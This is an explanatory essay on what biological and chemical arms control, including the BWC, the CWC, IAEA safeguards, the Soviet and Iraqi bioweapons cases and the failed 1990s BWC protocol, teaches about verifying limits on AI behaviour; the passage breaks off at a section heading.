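# Lessons from biological and chemical arms control for verifying limits on AI behaviour

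## What verification means in arms control

Most states have renounced disease and poison as weapons through two treaties, the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). The BWC opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. The United Nations disarmament office (UNODA) lists 189 member states on its treaty page, *Biological Weapons Convention*. None of the treaty's fifteen articles provides for inspections, and negotiators spent years trying to add an inspection system before failing in 2001. The CWC opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. Its members must declare any chemical weapons they hold and the parts of their chemical industry that could help make them. A permanent body in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), sends inspectors to check the declarations and witness the destruction of stockpiles.

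A BWC member that suspects another of cheating therefore has few options. The 1972 text, reproduced by the non-profit NTI (Nuclear Threat Initiative), requires members to consult one another about problems and allows them to take a complaint, with evidence, to the UN Security Council. The Council may then investigate, unless one of its five permanent members vetoes the investigation. The arms control specialist Jonathan Tucker called this option ineffective in his assessment from about 2002, *Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) Compliance Protocol*.

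Both treaties now serve as precedents in the debate over limits on artificial intelligence (AI). Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, compare autonomous weapons with biological agents because a state can develop either with civilian equipment. They warn that rules on military AI could end up like the BWC, with signatures and voluntary reports but no checks on compliance. Whether the CWC offers a better model depends on why its members could accept inspections and on what inspections can show.

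### Bans that turn on purpose

Both treaties define forbidden substances by purpose, type and quantity rather than by a simple list. Article I of the BWC forbids members to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no protective or other peaceful justification. It also bans outright any weapons or delivery equipment designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes. The CWC has the same structure. Under its Article II, every toxic chemical and every precursor (an ingredient used to make one) is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research and medicine, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that do not depend on toxicity, and law enforcement.

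Under what lawyers call the general purpose criterion, the legality of a substance depends on what its holder intends to do with it. Armies used chlorine as a weapon in the First World War, and chemical companies now use it in ordinary products. Botulinum toxin can be a weapon but is also a medicine, and it falls under both the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention because it is a poison made by a living organism.

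The criterion keeps the bans from going out of date. The CWC's lists of chemicals, called "schedules", mainly guide where inspectors look. As OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains, any chemical intended for use as a weapon counts as one whether or not it is listed, so a state cannot escape the treaty by inventing a new poison.

Verification is harder as a result, because an inspector can measure what a substance is and how much of it there is, but has to infer what it is for. Quantity helps with that inference, because a few vials of toxin in a clinic and a warehouse full of it call for different explanations. In places the CWC sets numerical thresholds for judging purpose. A plant built to make a chemical that could serve as a weapon generally counts as a chemical weapons production facility if the country has no permitted use for more than one tonne of the chemical a year and the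 plant's capacity is at least one tonne. The BWC contains no such figures, and Tucker observed that judging compliance with it may come down to a subjective view of intent.

### What verification can establish

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps an agreement. This follows the definition adopted by a panel of government experts in a report for the United Nations (2007). The panel also separated the two tasks, so that an international body may collect the evidence but the member states make the final judgement on compliance.

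The evidence can support claims of very different strength, and nuclear inspections provide the clearest terms for them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons keep their nuclear material in peaceful use. Its inspectors ask whether a state's declaration is correct, meaning that every item in it is as described, and complete, meaning that the state left nothing out.

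Inspectors can confirm that a state has destroyed a declared weapon by watching the destruction. Confirming that the state has no other weapons is harder, because the state chooses where to hide them and inspectors would have to search every possible place, including those nobody has thought of. Finding nothing in one place doesn't show that the next is empty. A landlord who watches a former tenant cut a key in half has a similar problem, since the tenant may have a copy, but the landlord can change the lock, and a government has no remedy that simple.

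Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, writes in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* that for about twenty years the agency's inspectors concentrated on declared material at declared facilities and did not look for undeclared material elsewhere in a country. The discovery of a secret Iraqi nuclear weapons programme in 1991 exposed the flaw in this approach. The agency then began to assess each state as a whole, using all the relevant information it had, and later gained wider access through a supplementary agreement called the additional protocol.

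Even with that access, completeness remains harder to establish. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use in 75 of the states with full safeguards agreements. For another 92, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared. Of these, 61 had an additional protocol in force, and the agency was still evaluating whether anything undeclared existed there; the other 31 had no protocol. The number of states with the full conclusion was again 75 for 2025, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

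Rockwood argues that no system can give absolute assurance that nothing is hidden, but that inspectors can look for the signs a hidden programme would leave, and that failing to find them is evidence that there is no such programme. Some governments have objected that the IAEA should stop trying to show this because nobody can prove a negative. In 2003 the IAEA reported that it had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, and no such programme existed.

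A search that finds nothing is stronger evidence that there is no hidden stockpile if it was likely to find one that existed. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 10% chance that a state has a hidden stockpile, and a search would find it four times in five. If the search finds nothing, the inspector's estimate should fall to about 2% (0.02 divided by 0.92). If the search would find the stockpile only one time in five, the estimate should fall only to about 8%. This is one reason access matters so much, and why the IAEA has held that it cannot deal with completeness effectively without a high level of cooperation from the state.

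Verification also has to produce findings early enough to be useful. Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, gave the usual standard in the 1980s while working on a treaty to eliminate intermediate-range missiles. New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification* quotes him as saying that verification is effective if a party can detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the violator the benefit of the violation. Fetter (1998) applied the same test to deep cuts in nuclear arsenals.

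This standard allows small violations to go unnoticed if they would not matter militarily. It also requires that detecting a violation and responding to it together take less time than the violator needs to gain from it. A method that works well against a slow violation can therefore be useless against a fast one. Tucker noted that modern fermentation equipment could grow a militarily significant quantity of a pathogen in days, so even a thorough annual visit would be a poor safeguard.

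### The tools

Most inspection systems start from a declaration, in which a state formally lists its relevant sites, materials and activities. CWC members must submit theirs within 30 days of the treaty taking effect for them, according to *Information About the Convention*, by India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention. A declaration gives inspectors something definite to check. It also eases the problem of intent, because leaving out an item that had to be declared is itself a breach, whatever the item was for.

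A routine inspection is a planned or randomly selected visit to a declared site, made without any accusation. Singapore Customs, which explains the CWC to companies there, describes these visits as cooperative rather than investigative. They are good for testing whether a declaration is correct but much less useful for testing whether it is complete, because inspectors visit only sites the state has declared.

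A challenge inspection is meant to fill that gap. A state that suspects a violation can request a short-notice inspection of any site, declared or not. Under the CWC, the inspected state has no right to refuse, though "managed access" rules let it protect secrets while inspectors determine whether it is complying. The IAEA's nearest equivalent, the special inspection, needs the consent of the state concerned.

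The United Nations panel was guarded about how much such inspections achieve in practice. There is no guarantee that a state will be willing to request one and know which site to name, or that the inspectors will arrive before the evidence is gone and see enough once inside. Tucker pointed out that advanced drug factories have built-in cleaning systems that could remove every trace of a biological agent within a few hours. Parties to some agreements routinely use challenge inspections to build confidence, while parties to others consider them so sensitive that they hardly ever use them.

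To know which site to name, states usually depend on national technical means, which are their own satellites and other intelligence systems. States can use these without permission and can observe undeclared sites. Allan Krass's 1985 study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) described how arms treaties protected them. The parties promised not to interfere with each other's technical means or defeat them through deliberate concealment. They kept the right to obstruct intelligence-gathering on anything unrelated to the treaty, which left the line between verification and spying unclear. National technical means also favour rich states, because a country without satellites has to rely on an international inspectorate or on what its allies choose to share.

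### How many agreements have any oversight

The nuclear and chemical inspectorates are well known, but many arms control agreements have no inspectors. Wan and colleagues used a database at Uppsala University in Sweden to sort 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021 by their level of oversight. The largest group, nearly 40% of the agreements, has no oversight at all. The others, from strongest to weakest, let an independent body check what states report, have states report on themselves without any check, or offer only consultation. On its text, the BWC belongs with the agreements that offer only consultation.

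The count gives a minor regional pact the same weight as a treaty on nuclear missiles, so it measures how common oversight is, not how much of the world's weaponry it covers. The trend over time is more informative. Seventeen new agreements with independent verification, including the CWC, date from the 1990s, and none from the following decade. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

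In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100, based on features such as the depth of inspectors' access and whether inspections happen automatically. Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk weapons, but there were large exceptions. The BWC scored 18.82, against 58.69 for START I, the 1991 nuclear treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. They chose the weights themselves, so the decimals mean little, but a gap of 40 points is harder to explain by the weighting. They attribute the exceptions more to the politics of each negotiation than to the danger of the weapon.

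### Constraints on behaviour

Arms control has mostly dealt with physical things, such as missiles, warheads and tonnes of nerve agent. A behavioural constraint, by contrast, is a rule on what an AI system must, may or cannot do. A state might promise that a human can override each of its autonomous weapons, meaning that a person can actually stop or redirect the weapon in time to affect the outcome. A developer might promise that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability, such as guiding a novice through producing a pathogen.

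The two promises need different kinds of evidence. An operator can show a visitor that an override works, at least on the weapon in front of them and under the conditions of the test. Showing that a model lacks a capability raises the landlord's problem again, because a tester who fails to draw the capability out may only have asked in the wrong way. Purpose also matters, because a military can take a model built for logistics and use it to choose targets, as Wan, Tefera and colleagues note.

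A destroyed chemical shell stays destroyed, but the owner of an AI system can change its behaviour after the inspectors leave, by altering the code around the model or by fine-tuning it (training the finished model further, at a small fraction of the original cost). The inspectors' findings therefore apply only to the version they examined, which the owner may already have replaced.

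## Secret biological weapons programmes in the Soviet Union and Iraq

The Soviet Union and Iraq both signed the BWC in 1972 and went on to make biological weapons in secret. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositaries, the governments that keep its official documents. According to UNMOVIC, a later UN inspection body, Iraq did not ratify the treaty until June 1991, so the BWC did not fully bind it while its programme ran. Outsiders exposed both programmes without a BWC inspectorate, and how they did it is the best available evidence of what one might have found.

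### Why the 1972 treaty had no inspectors

Britain proposed a draft treaty on biological weapons alone in July 1969. According to Asia Times' *Nobody is checking on bioweapons violations* (2021), the original British proposal would have required states to identify facilities that could serve a weapons programme and to let an international agency inspect them. The Soviet Union insisted on a single treaty that also covered chemical weapons. It accepted a separate biological treaty in March 1971, but only with the verification provisions removed. The American and British governments agreed because they thought Soviet membership was essential.

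Accounts differ on how much verification American and Soviet negotiators removed from the draft Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). Sims (2001), in *Four Decades of Missed Opportunities to Strengthen the BWC*, lists what they took out between April and August 1971, including an explicit ban on using the weapons, all mention of research, and a role for the UN Secretary-General in investigating alleged breaches. Routine inspections are not on that list. Tucker, in *Biological Weapons Breakdown*, writes more broadly that the two superpowers dropped all formal verification provisions.

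The United States did little to resist. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons unconditionally in November 1969, without waiting for a treaty. Because the United States had decided to do without these weapons whatever Moscow did, it probably had less reason to insist on checking. According to Sims, Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger also seem to have wanted almost any biological treaty finished quickly, to clear the way for the last stage of the SALT I talks on nuclear arms.

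American officials had demanded more assurance for a ban on chemical weapons than for one on biological weapons. According to the US State Department's history of the negotiations, they argued that many states kept chemical weapons to deter chemical attack and would be reluctant to give them up without reliable assurance that other states had none. They thought biological weapons presented "less intractable problems" and that a ban on them need not wait for agreement on chemical weapons.

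That left the complaint to the Security Council, where the two superpowers could use their vetoes to protect themselves and their allies. Several neutral states, led on this issue by Alva Myrdal of Sweden, wanted to let the Council begin fact-finding without a veto and allow vetoes only at a later stage, but their amendment failed. The UN General Assembly commended the treaty in December 1971 by 110 votes to none, with France abstaining partly because it considered the international controls inadequate. Sims noted that thirty years later no member had ever used the complaint procedure.

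### An outbreak in Sverdlovsk

In 1973, a year after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, nominally a civilian body under the Ministry of Health. Its institutes researched, developed and produced biological weapons, while the armed forces ran their own sites. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) reports that one plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, had an estimated capacity to produce 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days. American officials learned the full extent of the operation only after Kazakhstan became independent and let a team visit in 1995.

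The first public sign of the programme was an accident. On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military laboratory complex in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people. People who had worked in the programme later explained that maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter in a vent. At least 66 people died. The KGB, the Soviet security service, confiscated the hospital records, and officials blamed meat from infected animals. The cover story was plausible because anthrax was common among livestock in the region and sheep had died of it that April.

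News of the deaths reached the West six months later, through a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt. American analysts then re-examined satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring. They found evidence whose importance they had not recognised at the time: roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and a visit to the city by the Soviet defence minister.

The American government used the BWC's consultation article to ask Moscow about the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak, making its third request in 1981. Each time, Moscow blamed tainted meat. Sims faults the American government for never calling a meeting of all the treaty's members, a procedure the members had agreed on in 1980.

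The meat story also convinced some people who had no reason to protect the Soviet Union. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, to review the intelligence, and he doubted it. An American academic who was living in Sverdlovsk at the time reported seeing nothing unusual. In 1988 Soviet doctors toured the United States with details of 96 cases. They described 79 as intestinal and 17 as skin infections, and said none were caught by breathing in spores. The following year Meselson told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet account.

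Meselson changed his position after investigating in Sverdlovsk in 1992 and 1993. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) started from a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had drawn up to compensate the families. They checked the names against gravestones and pathologists' notes, and asked relatives where each person had been during the day in early April. Of the 66 patients whose whereabouts they could establish, 60 had lived or worked in a strip about 4 km long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 km away.

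Five of the victims helped to fix the date of the release. They were army reservists who lived and worked elsewhere in the city but had attended classes at a base next to Compound 19, starting on 2 April. Airport weather records show that the wind blew along the strip for most of 2 April but rarely during the rest of the month. The first victims fell ill on 4 April. Contaminated meat would not explain why the cases lay along the path of the wind.

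The map showed where the spores came from, but not whether they were meant for weapons or defence. Meselson and colleagues estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram had escaped, an amount that could have come from the defensive research the BWC allows. American intelligence analysts thought pounds must have escaped. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, later said that Compound 19 produced anthrax on an industrial scale.

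### Defectors, and the visits to Russia

By the mid-1980s, American and British intelligence agencies had collected considerable evidence of a Soviet biological weapons programme, but it got their leaders' attention only after Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in late 1989. Pasechnik had directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and described the programme from the inside. President George H. W. Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher raised the matter with Mikhail Gorbachev, who invited an American and British team to see some of the sites.

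The team visited four institutes in January 1991. It had spent months negotiating the terms, which gave the hosts time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At Obolensk, officials cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories. At Koltsovo, technicians admitted working on smallpox, but their superiors contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute, the guides said that milling machines were for grinding salt. Alibek, who took part in the visits on the Soviet side and defected soon afterwards, confirmed that the hosts had set out to deceive the team.

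Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, led Russia when the Soviet Union broke up. In February 1992 he told Bush that the Soviet Union had violated the BWC and that a weapons facility had caused the anthrax deaths. He repeated the admission publicly in May. But a senior general was still denying the facility's role in 1998, and Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, recalls Russian diplomats again blaming tainted meat for the outbreak in later treaty talks.

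In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on a more formal series of visits, usually called the trilateral process. Russia promised access to any non-military biological site at any time, subject to the protection of commercial secrets. The visitors gave about 24 hours' notice. American and British teams went to Pokrov and Berdsk in October 1993, and to Omutninsk and Obolensk in January 1994.

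Russia defined each site by its legal boundary, so where several organisations shared a location, the visitors could examine only one of them unless they gave up another visit. At three of the four sites, they still found features that made little sense for civilian work, including large production lines in hardened buildings, chambers for testing germs as aerosols, and space for weapon-filling equipment. These findings confirmed what the defectors had described but did not establish whether the work had stopped.

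Russia also insisted on visits in return. In February 1994, its experts inspected a government animal disease laboratory and two sites belonging to the drug company Pfizer in the United States, and in March they inspected a vaccine company in Liverpool. Pfizer was so worried about its trade secrets that it agreed to the visits only after Vice President Al Gore intervened. The affair alarmed the rest of the American drug industry, which affected the later attempt to set up inspections under the BWC.

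The process then stalled over military laboratories, which the 1992 agreement had left for later and which probably held the core of the programme. Russia never let the visitors into them. In 1994 the American and British governments gave a confidential account of their own past weapons work, but Russia's account that October fell well short of what they expected. Other business with Moscow also competed for attention and looked more likely to succeed. The process ended with a letter from the Russian foreign minister in April 1996, which the American government did not answer.

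### Growth medium in Iraq

Inspectors in Iraq had far more power. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its biological, chemical and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles, and kept a trade embargo in place until it did. A new body, the UN Special Commission, could inspect wherever it chose. Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, said openly that his government cooperated only to get the sanctions lifted.

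For four years Iraq said it had never had a biological weapons programme, only a small military research project with ten staff that had produced ten papers. Inspecting buildings did not disprove this. In autumn 1994, according to the Federation of American Scientists, the UN Special Commission reviewed everything it had learned from inspections and other governments, and tried to account for the equipment and growth medium Iraq had acquired.

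Growth medium is the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria. Producing anthrax takes far more of it than hospitals use to diagnose infections, so the Commission compared what Iraq had bought with what its hospitals could have used. It published the result in an April report for the United Nations (1995).

In 1988 alone, Iraq imported nearly 39,000 kg of bacterial growth media, supposedly for hospitals. By Iraq's own figures, all its hospitals together used less than 200 kg a year, so the purchase would have lasted more than 190 years. The manufacturer guaranteed the product for only four or five years, and a five-year supply would have been about 1,000 kg.

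The packaging was also wrong for hospitals. Growth medium spoils quickly after opening, so hospitals buy it in packets of up to a kilogram, but this shipment came in drums of 25 to 100 kg. It lacked the types that hospitals use most, and the types it contained were suitable for growing the bacteria that cause anthrax and botulism.

Inspectors found about 22 tons still in storage, which left some 17 tons missing. Iraq called the purchase a one-off mistake. It said it had sent the missing drums to provincial hospitals, where rioters destroyed them and the paperwork after the war. Iraq had apparently sent drums only to regions where there were riots. When the Commission asked for proof, Iraq produced documents that it later admitted having "recreated". The Commission also learned of further purchases in 1989 and 1990, which made the claim of a one-off mistake hard to believe. Throughout the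 period, the health ministry kept buying its usual small packets through its own import office.

This evidence did not prove that Iraq had made a weapon, but it ruled out Iraq's innocent explanation. Iraq had also bought a dryer that could turn bacteria into particles of 1 to 10 micrometres, a size suited to spreading disease through the air, and a foreign supplier confirmed that Iraq had tried to order virulent strains of anthrax. At Al Hakam, a remote plant that Iraq said made animal feed, the builders had fitted costly air filters to the animal house and worked in great secrecy. By June 1995, the inspectors saw a high risk that Iraq had used the materials to produce agents for biological weapons, according to the United Nations' *Ninth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission*.

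On 1 July 1995, Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive programme and produced biological agents at Al Hakam, but denied putting them into weapons. It kept to that position in a supposedly complete declaration on 4 August. Three days later General Hussein Kamel, who had overseen Iraq's weapons programmes, left Baghdad for Jordan. The government, probably expecting him to talk, blamed him for hiding information and invited the inspectors back. On 17 August, it told them it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents.

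Five weeks before Kamel defected, the accounting had already forced Iraq to admit that it had a biological weapons programme, although people often credit his defection with exposing it. The defection led Iraq to admit that it had also produced weapons.

Iraq now declared at least 19,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin, 8,500 litres of anthrax and 2,200 litres of aflatoxin, a poison made by mould. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995) lists these totals, along with the Commission's warning that they were based on Iraq's own statements and that it did not believe the account was complete. According to the Middle East Policy Council's *New Era Threat*, the Commission later calculated that Iraq had imported enough yeast extract, another nutrient, to make three to four times as much anthrax as it had declared.

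### What a routine visit would have found

If the BWC had provided for routine inspections of declared sites from the start, the Daura plant near Baghdad would have been an obvious site to declare, since it made vaccine against foot-and-mouth disease. An inspector there in the summer of 1990 would have correctly reported a vaccine factory. By November Iraq was using the plant's six vaccine fermenters to make botulinum toxin, and by mid-January 1991 it had produced about 5,400 litres. The inspector's finding would have gone out of date within months, and findings about software can go out of date even faster. Sines, in *Iraq's Biological Warfare Program*, warned that Iraq could start rebuilding its production if it expected even a few days without inspectors.

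Al Hakam would have been a harder test, because Iraq built it in secret and would have been unlikely to list it. If inspectors had got in, they might have wondered about the filters. Officials at Compound 19, a military site, said they were developing a vaccine, which the BWC permits.

The visits to Biopreparat come closest to a real trial of inspection. The teams included experts who had Pasechnik's information about what to look for, and they still found no conclusive proof. A routine team without a defector's help would have had less reason to question the salt. It could still have raised suspicions about a site on its list, because aerosol chambers and hardened production halls are hard to explain away and a refusal to open a door is itself some evidence. But it would have struggled to confirm or dispel those suspicions.

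Growth-medium accounting would be the easiest of the successful methods to build into a treaty. Members could declare their purchases, and inspectors could compare them with civilian need without seeing any laboratory secrets. But the method worked in Iraq partly because Iraq bought enormous quantities abroad, from suppliers whose governments were willing to share their records. A country that made its own growth medium would leave no foreign sales records. The embargo also helped by giving Iraq a reason to keep answering questions.

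Both programmes left traces that outsiders could eventually interpret, but this took a defector, a failed filter or the powers that the Security Council had imposed on a defeated country. The comparison may still overstate the chance of detection, because it cannot include programmes that nobody has exposed.

The evidence also came far too late to meet Nitze's standard of timely detection. Biopreparat had existed for 19 years when Yeltsin made his admission. Iraq had its filled bombs and warheads deployed at four locations in January 1991, during the Gulf War, but inspectors learned of them only in August 1995.

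## The failed negotiations on biological inspections, 1991 to 2001

A proposal to negotiate stronger compliance rules for the BWC came up in September 1991 at the treaty's third review conference, a meeting members hold about every five years. Ward, later the deputy head of the American delegation, writes that the United States blocked the proposal because it thought no international system could verify a ban on biological weapons. The members settled for a study of the technical options, which led to almost seven years of negotiation and a draft agreement of more than 200 pages. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001.

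### The expert study and the 1994 mandate

The study group became known as VEREX, short for "verification experts". It met four times in Geneva between March 1992 and September 1993 and identified 21 possible measures, according to the Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts' *Report* (1993). These included off-site measures, such as declarations, and on-site measures, such as visits. The experts judged each measure against six criteria and examined some combinations of measures, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 1993).

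They agreed that governments could not rely on any one measure, but that some measures, alone or together, could help to distinguish prohibited work from permitted work. They also agreed that greater openness could raise confidence that members were complying. Ward calls these results vague and inconclusive. *Allergic Reaction*, a summer 2001 article by the biological weapons specialist Rosenberg, takes them as confirmation that useful measures existed. The two readings are compatible, because a measure can raise confidence without being good enough to catch a determined cheat.

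VEREX had considered only science and technology. The BWC Special Conference's *Non-Paper of the Chairman of the Committee of the Whole* (1994) noted that governments got their first chance to weigh the politics at a special conference in September 1994. By then the revelations about Iraq and the Soviet Union had increased support for a new agreement, and American policy had changed. The Clinton administration still doubted that anyone could verify compliance with the BWC, but it thought that more openness about biological work could deter violations.

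The conference created a negotiating body called the Ad Hoc Group. Its mandate was to consider "appropriate measures, including possible verification measures" for a legally binding agreement (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025). The measures had to apply to all relevant facilities and activities while intruding as little as possible.

The mandate had four parts, and Ward traces most of them to particular sponsors. Western countries wanted measures to promote compliance. A closely related part on confidence-building drew on the voluntary reports that BWC members had agreed in 1986 to exchange. Russia made its support conditional on a part covering definitions and "objective criteria". Developing countries and China, acting together as the Non-Aligned Movement, insisted on a part about Article X of the BWC, which promises the fullest possible exchange of biological technology for peaceful purposes.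 Because the Ad Hoc Group worked by consensus, any sponsor could hold up the whole agreement until it was satisfied with its own part.

### From the rolling text to the composite text

Negotiations began in 1995, and about 55 states took an active part. The delegates divided the work by subject among coordinators (BWC Ad Hoc Group, 1996). An Iranian official handled definitions, a British diplomat handled compliance, and Tibor Tóth, a Hungarian ambassador who later chaired the negotiations, handled confidence-building.

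In July 1997 the delegates moved to a "rolling text", a single draft in which square brackets marked any wording that a delegation disputed. President Clinton had asked them to finish by 1998. By the spring of 2001, the draft had reached 343 pages and was still full of brackets.

Tóth tried to break the deadlock by consulting delegations privately for nine months and then writing a complete agreement himself. His "composite text", which he presented on 30 March 2001, kept the wording delegations had already accepted and proposed a compromise on each remaining dispute. He hoped to finish the negotiations before the BWC's next review conference in November.

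### How the composite text would have worked

*The Composite Protocol Text* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) compares Tóth's draft with the rolling text article by article. The draft was a protocol, a supplementary treaty that would bind only the states that joined it. A new organisation with a permanent staff and a 51-member executive council would run the system.

Each member would first have made two declarations about its past. One covered any offensive weapons work between 1946 and the date on which the BWC took effect for that state. The other covered defensive work during the ten years before the protocol took effect. After that, members would have declared the following every year:

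- biodefence programmes, with details of the larger facilities
- laboratories with the highest level of biological containment
- laboratories at the next level down, if they were larger than 100 square metres and had made vaccines or certain other products, or had genetically modified a listed germ or toxin
- larger containment facilities for plant diseases
- work with listed germs and toxins that involved certain kinds of production, genetic engineering or aerosols
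- plants making vaccines and some other microbial products.

The list of germs and toxins helped determine which sites a state would have had to declare. It did not define what counted as a weapon, so the BWC's general purpose criterion still applied. A state that failed to submit its declarations would have lost access to other states' declarations and faced further penalties if the delay continued.

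The organisation's staff would then have checked the declarations, partly through "randomly selected transparency visits". These resembled the routine inspections of other treaties but were weaker. A team of at most four people would have spent up to two days at a declared site, without taking samples, and the host government would have decided how much they saw. The stated purpose was to increase confidence that declarations matched the facility's activities.

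The text would have allowed few visits. It capped visits of all kinds at 120 a year worldwide, of which 60 to 90 would normally be random. No state would have received more than seven random visits in a year, and no facility more than three in five years. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, assumed that states would declare about 2,500 facilities, which gives each one a 3.6% annual chance of a random visit even at the maximum of 90. At that rate an average facility would wait about 28 years for a visit, whereas Iraq had converted its Daura plant within months. A violator using a declared site for ten years would have about a 30% chance of receiving at least one random visit.

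In addition to random visits, the staff or another member could ask a state to explain a declaration that looked wrong or incomplete. Members could also ask about a site that a state should have declared but had not. If written answers and consultations did not settle the matter, the state could offer a visit. If it did not, the executive council could decide to send one.

For serious suspicions, a member could request an investigation. A field investigation would have examined an alleged attack or a suspicious outbreak of disease, while a facility investigation would have examined a particular site. Press reports alone would not have counted as evidence of a suspicious outbreak. The voting rules depended on what had happened and where:

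| Subject of the request | Rule for the executive council |
|---|---|
| Alleged use of biological weapons on the requesting state's territory | Goes ahead unless three quarters vote against |
| Alleged use on another state's territory | Goes ahead unless a simple majority votes against |
| Suspicious outbreak on the requesting state's territory | Goes ahead unless two thirds vote against |
| Suspicious outbreak on another state's territory | Needs a simple majority in favour |
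| Suspected facility | Needs a simple majority in favour |

Under these rules, unlike those of the BWC, no state could have vetoed an investigation. The American government could have requested one after the anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk in 1979, although it would have needed a majority on the council. The investigated state would still have had the final say over what the investigators could see. Rosenberg argued that a request would at least have forced the Soviet Union to refuse access publicly, which might have restrained its later weapons work.

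### The trial visits

Several governments held practice visits to test the idea. Pearson and colleagues list eleven, reported between July 1996 and December 2000. Britain and Brazil reported jointly on a plant making vaccines and serum, and Iran reported on a similar plant of its own. Austria, Germany, Switzerland and the five Nordic countries, among others, held visits mostly at drug factories and other industrial sites. Spain and Australia held theirs at biodefence facilities.

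Rosenberg counted twelve trials, half of which involved more than one country or had foreign observers. She wrote that all of them concluded that visits would strengthen the BWC and that hosts could protect confidential information. The United States submitted no official report of a trial of its own.

The trial results are good evidence about the burden on an honest host, because companies and military laboratories let visitors in and judged afterwards that their secrets were safe. The results are much weaker evidence about detection, because the hosts volunteered and presumably had nothing to hide. To test detection, the organisers would have had to stage a violation at a site without telling the visitors. The trials also took place before Tóth wrote his final compromises, so none of them tested the complete system.

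### The American rejection

On 23 and 24 July 2001, speakers representing more than 50 of the negotiating states supported the composite text as the basis for a final agreement. On 25 July, the American ambassador told the delegates that the United States could not support the text even with changes, because many of its faults lay in the basic approach (Mahley, 2001, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*). Pearson and colleagues published a point-by-point reply in August. Rosenberg had answered earlier objections from American officials shortly before the speech.

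Mahley argued chiefly that the protocol would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance with the BWC. He said American officials had considered even the most intrusive inspections that were physically possible and concluded that these would not produce useful, accurate or complete information.

Rosenberg replied that the protocol was not designed to meet the American standard of timely detection. Mahley had told Congress as much in September 2000, saying that the United States was seeking openness that would make cheating more complicated. Rosenberg thought visits would either raise or settle suspicions, so that intelligence agencies could concentrate on the doubtful sites. She cited Douglas MacEachin, a former deputy director of the CIA, who thought the ideal place for a government to hide a weapons programme was inside a commercial plant. If it had to declare the plant and accept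 visits, it would probably move the work to a secret site, at greater cost and risk.

Pearson and colleagues added that Mahley had compared the protocol with an ideal system instead of with the BWC alone, under which a worried government has only press reports and its own intelligence.

The earlier visits to Soviet institutes produced useful information but proved nothing. They therefore support the modest case for inspections, and Mahley's claim went too far. But those teams had a defector's help, whereas visits under the protocol would have been short, rare and controlled by the host. Rosenberg's view that such visits would significantly deter cheats rested more on argument than on evidence.

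She also blamed American negotiators for much of the weakness they complained about. They had obtained the ban on sampling, the host's control over access and limits on which biodefence sites states had to declare. They had even changed the purpose of random visits, which in earlier drafts was to confirm that declarations were accurate. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but the resulting system was still weak.

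Mahley also objected that inspectors would go to the wrong places. The United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of facilities that could be relevant to the BWC, and their number and locations kept changing. States would declare an almost random selection of them, and inspectors would visit a random selection of those. Most visits would be to countries unlikely to build biological weapons, because most of the world's biological industry is there. He argued that the chemical treaty was a poor model because the plants that can make the ingredients of chemical weapons are fewer and easier to recognise.

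Pearson and colleagues answered that the declaration rules picked out the most relevant facilities. Surveys had put the number of such facilities at 30 to 50 in Canada, about 40 in Italy and about 50 across the five Nordic countries. These figures are compatible with Mahley's, because he counted every site that could be misused, while the surveys covered only sites that met the rules. The figures show that the system was manageable, but not that it covered the places where a government would cheat.

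Pearson and colleagues conceded that a state contemplating a weapons programme would be unlikely to join the protocol, because it might get caught. This suggests that the protocol would have had some deterrent effect, but it also means that inspectors would have spent their time in the states that least needed inspecting. Pearson and colleagues considered this unavoidable, since no group of countries would accept a system aimed only at suspects.

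### Drug companies and biodefence

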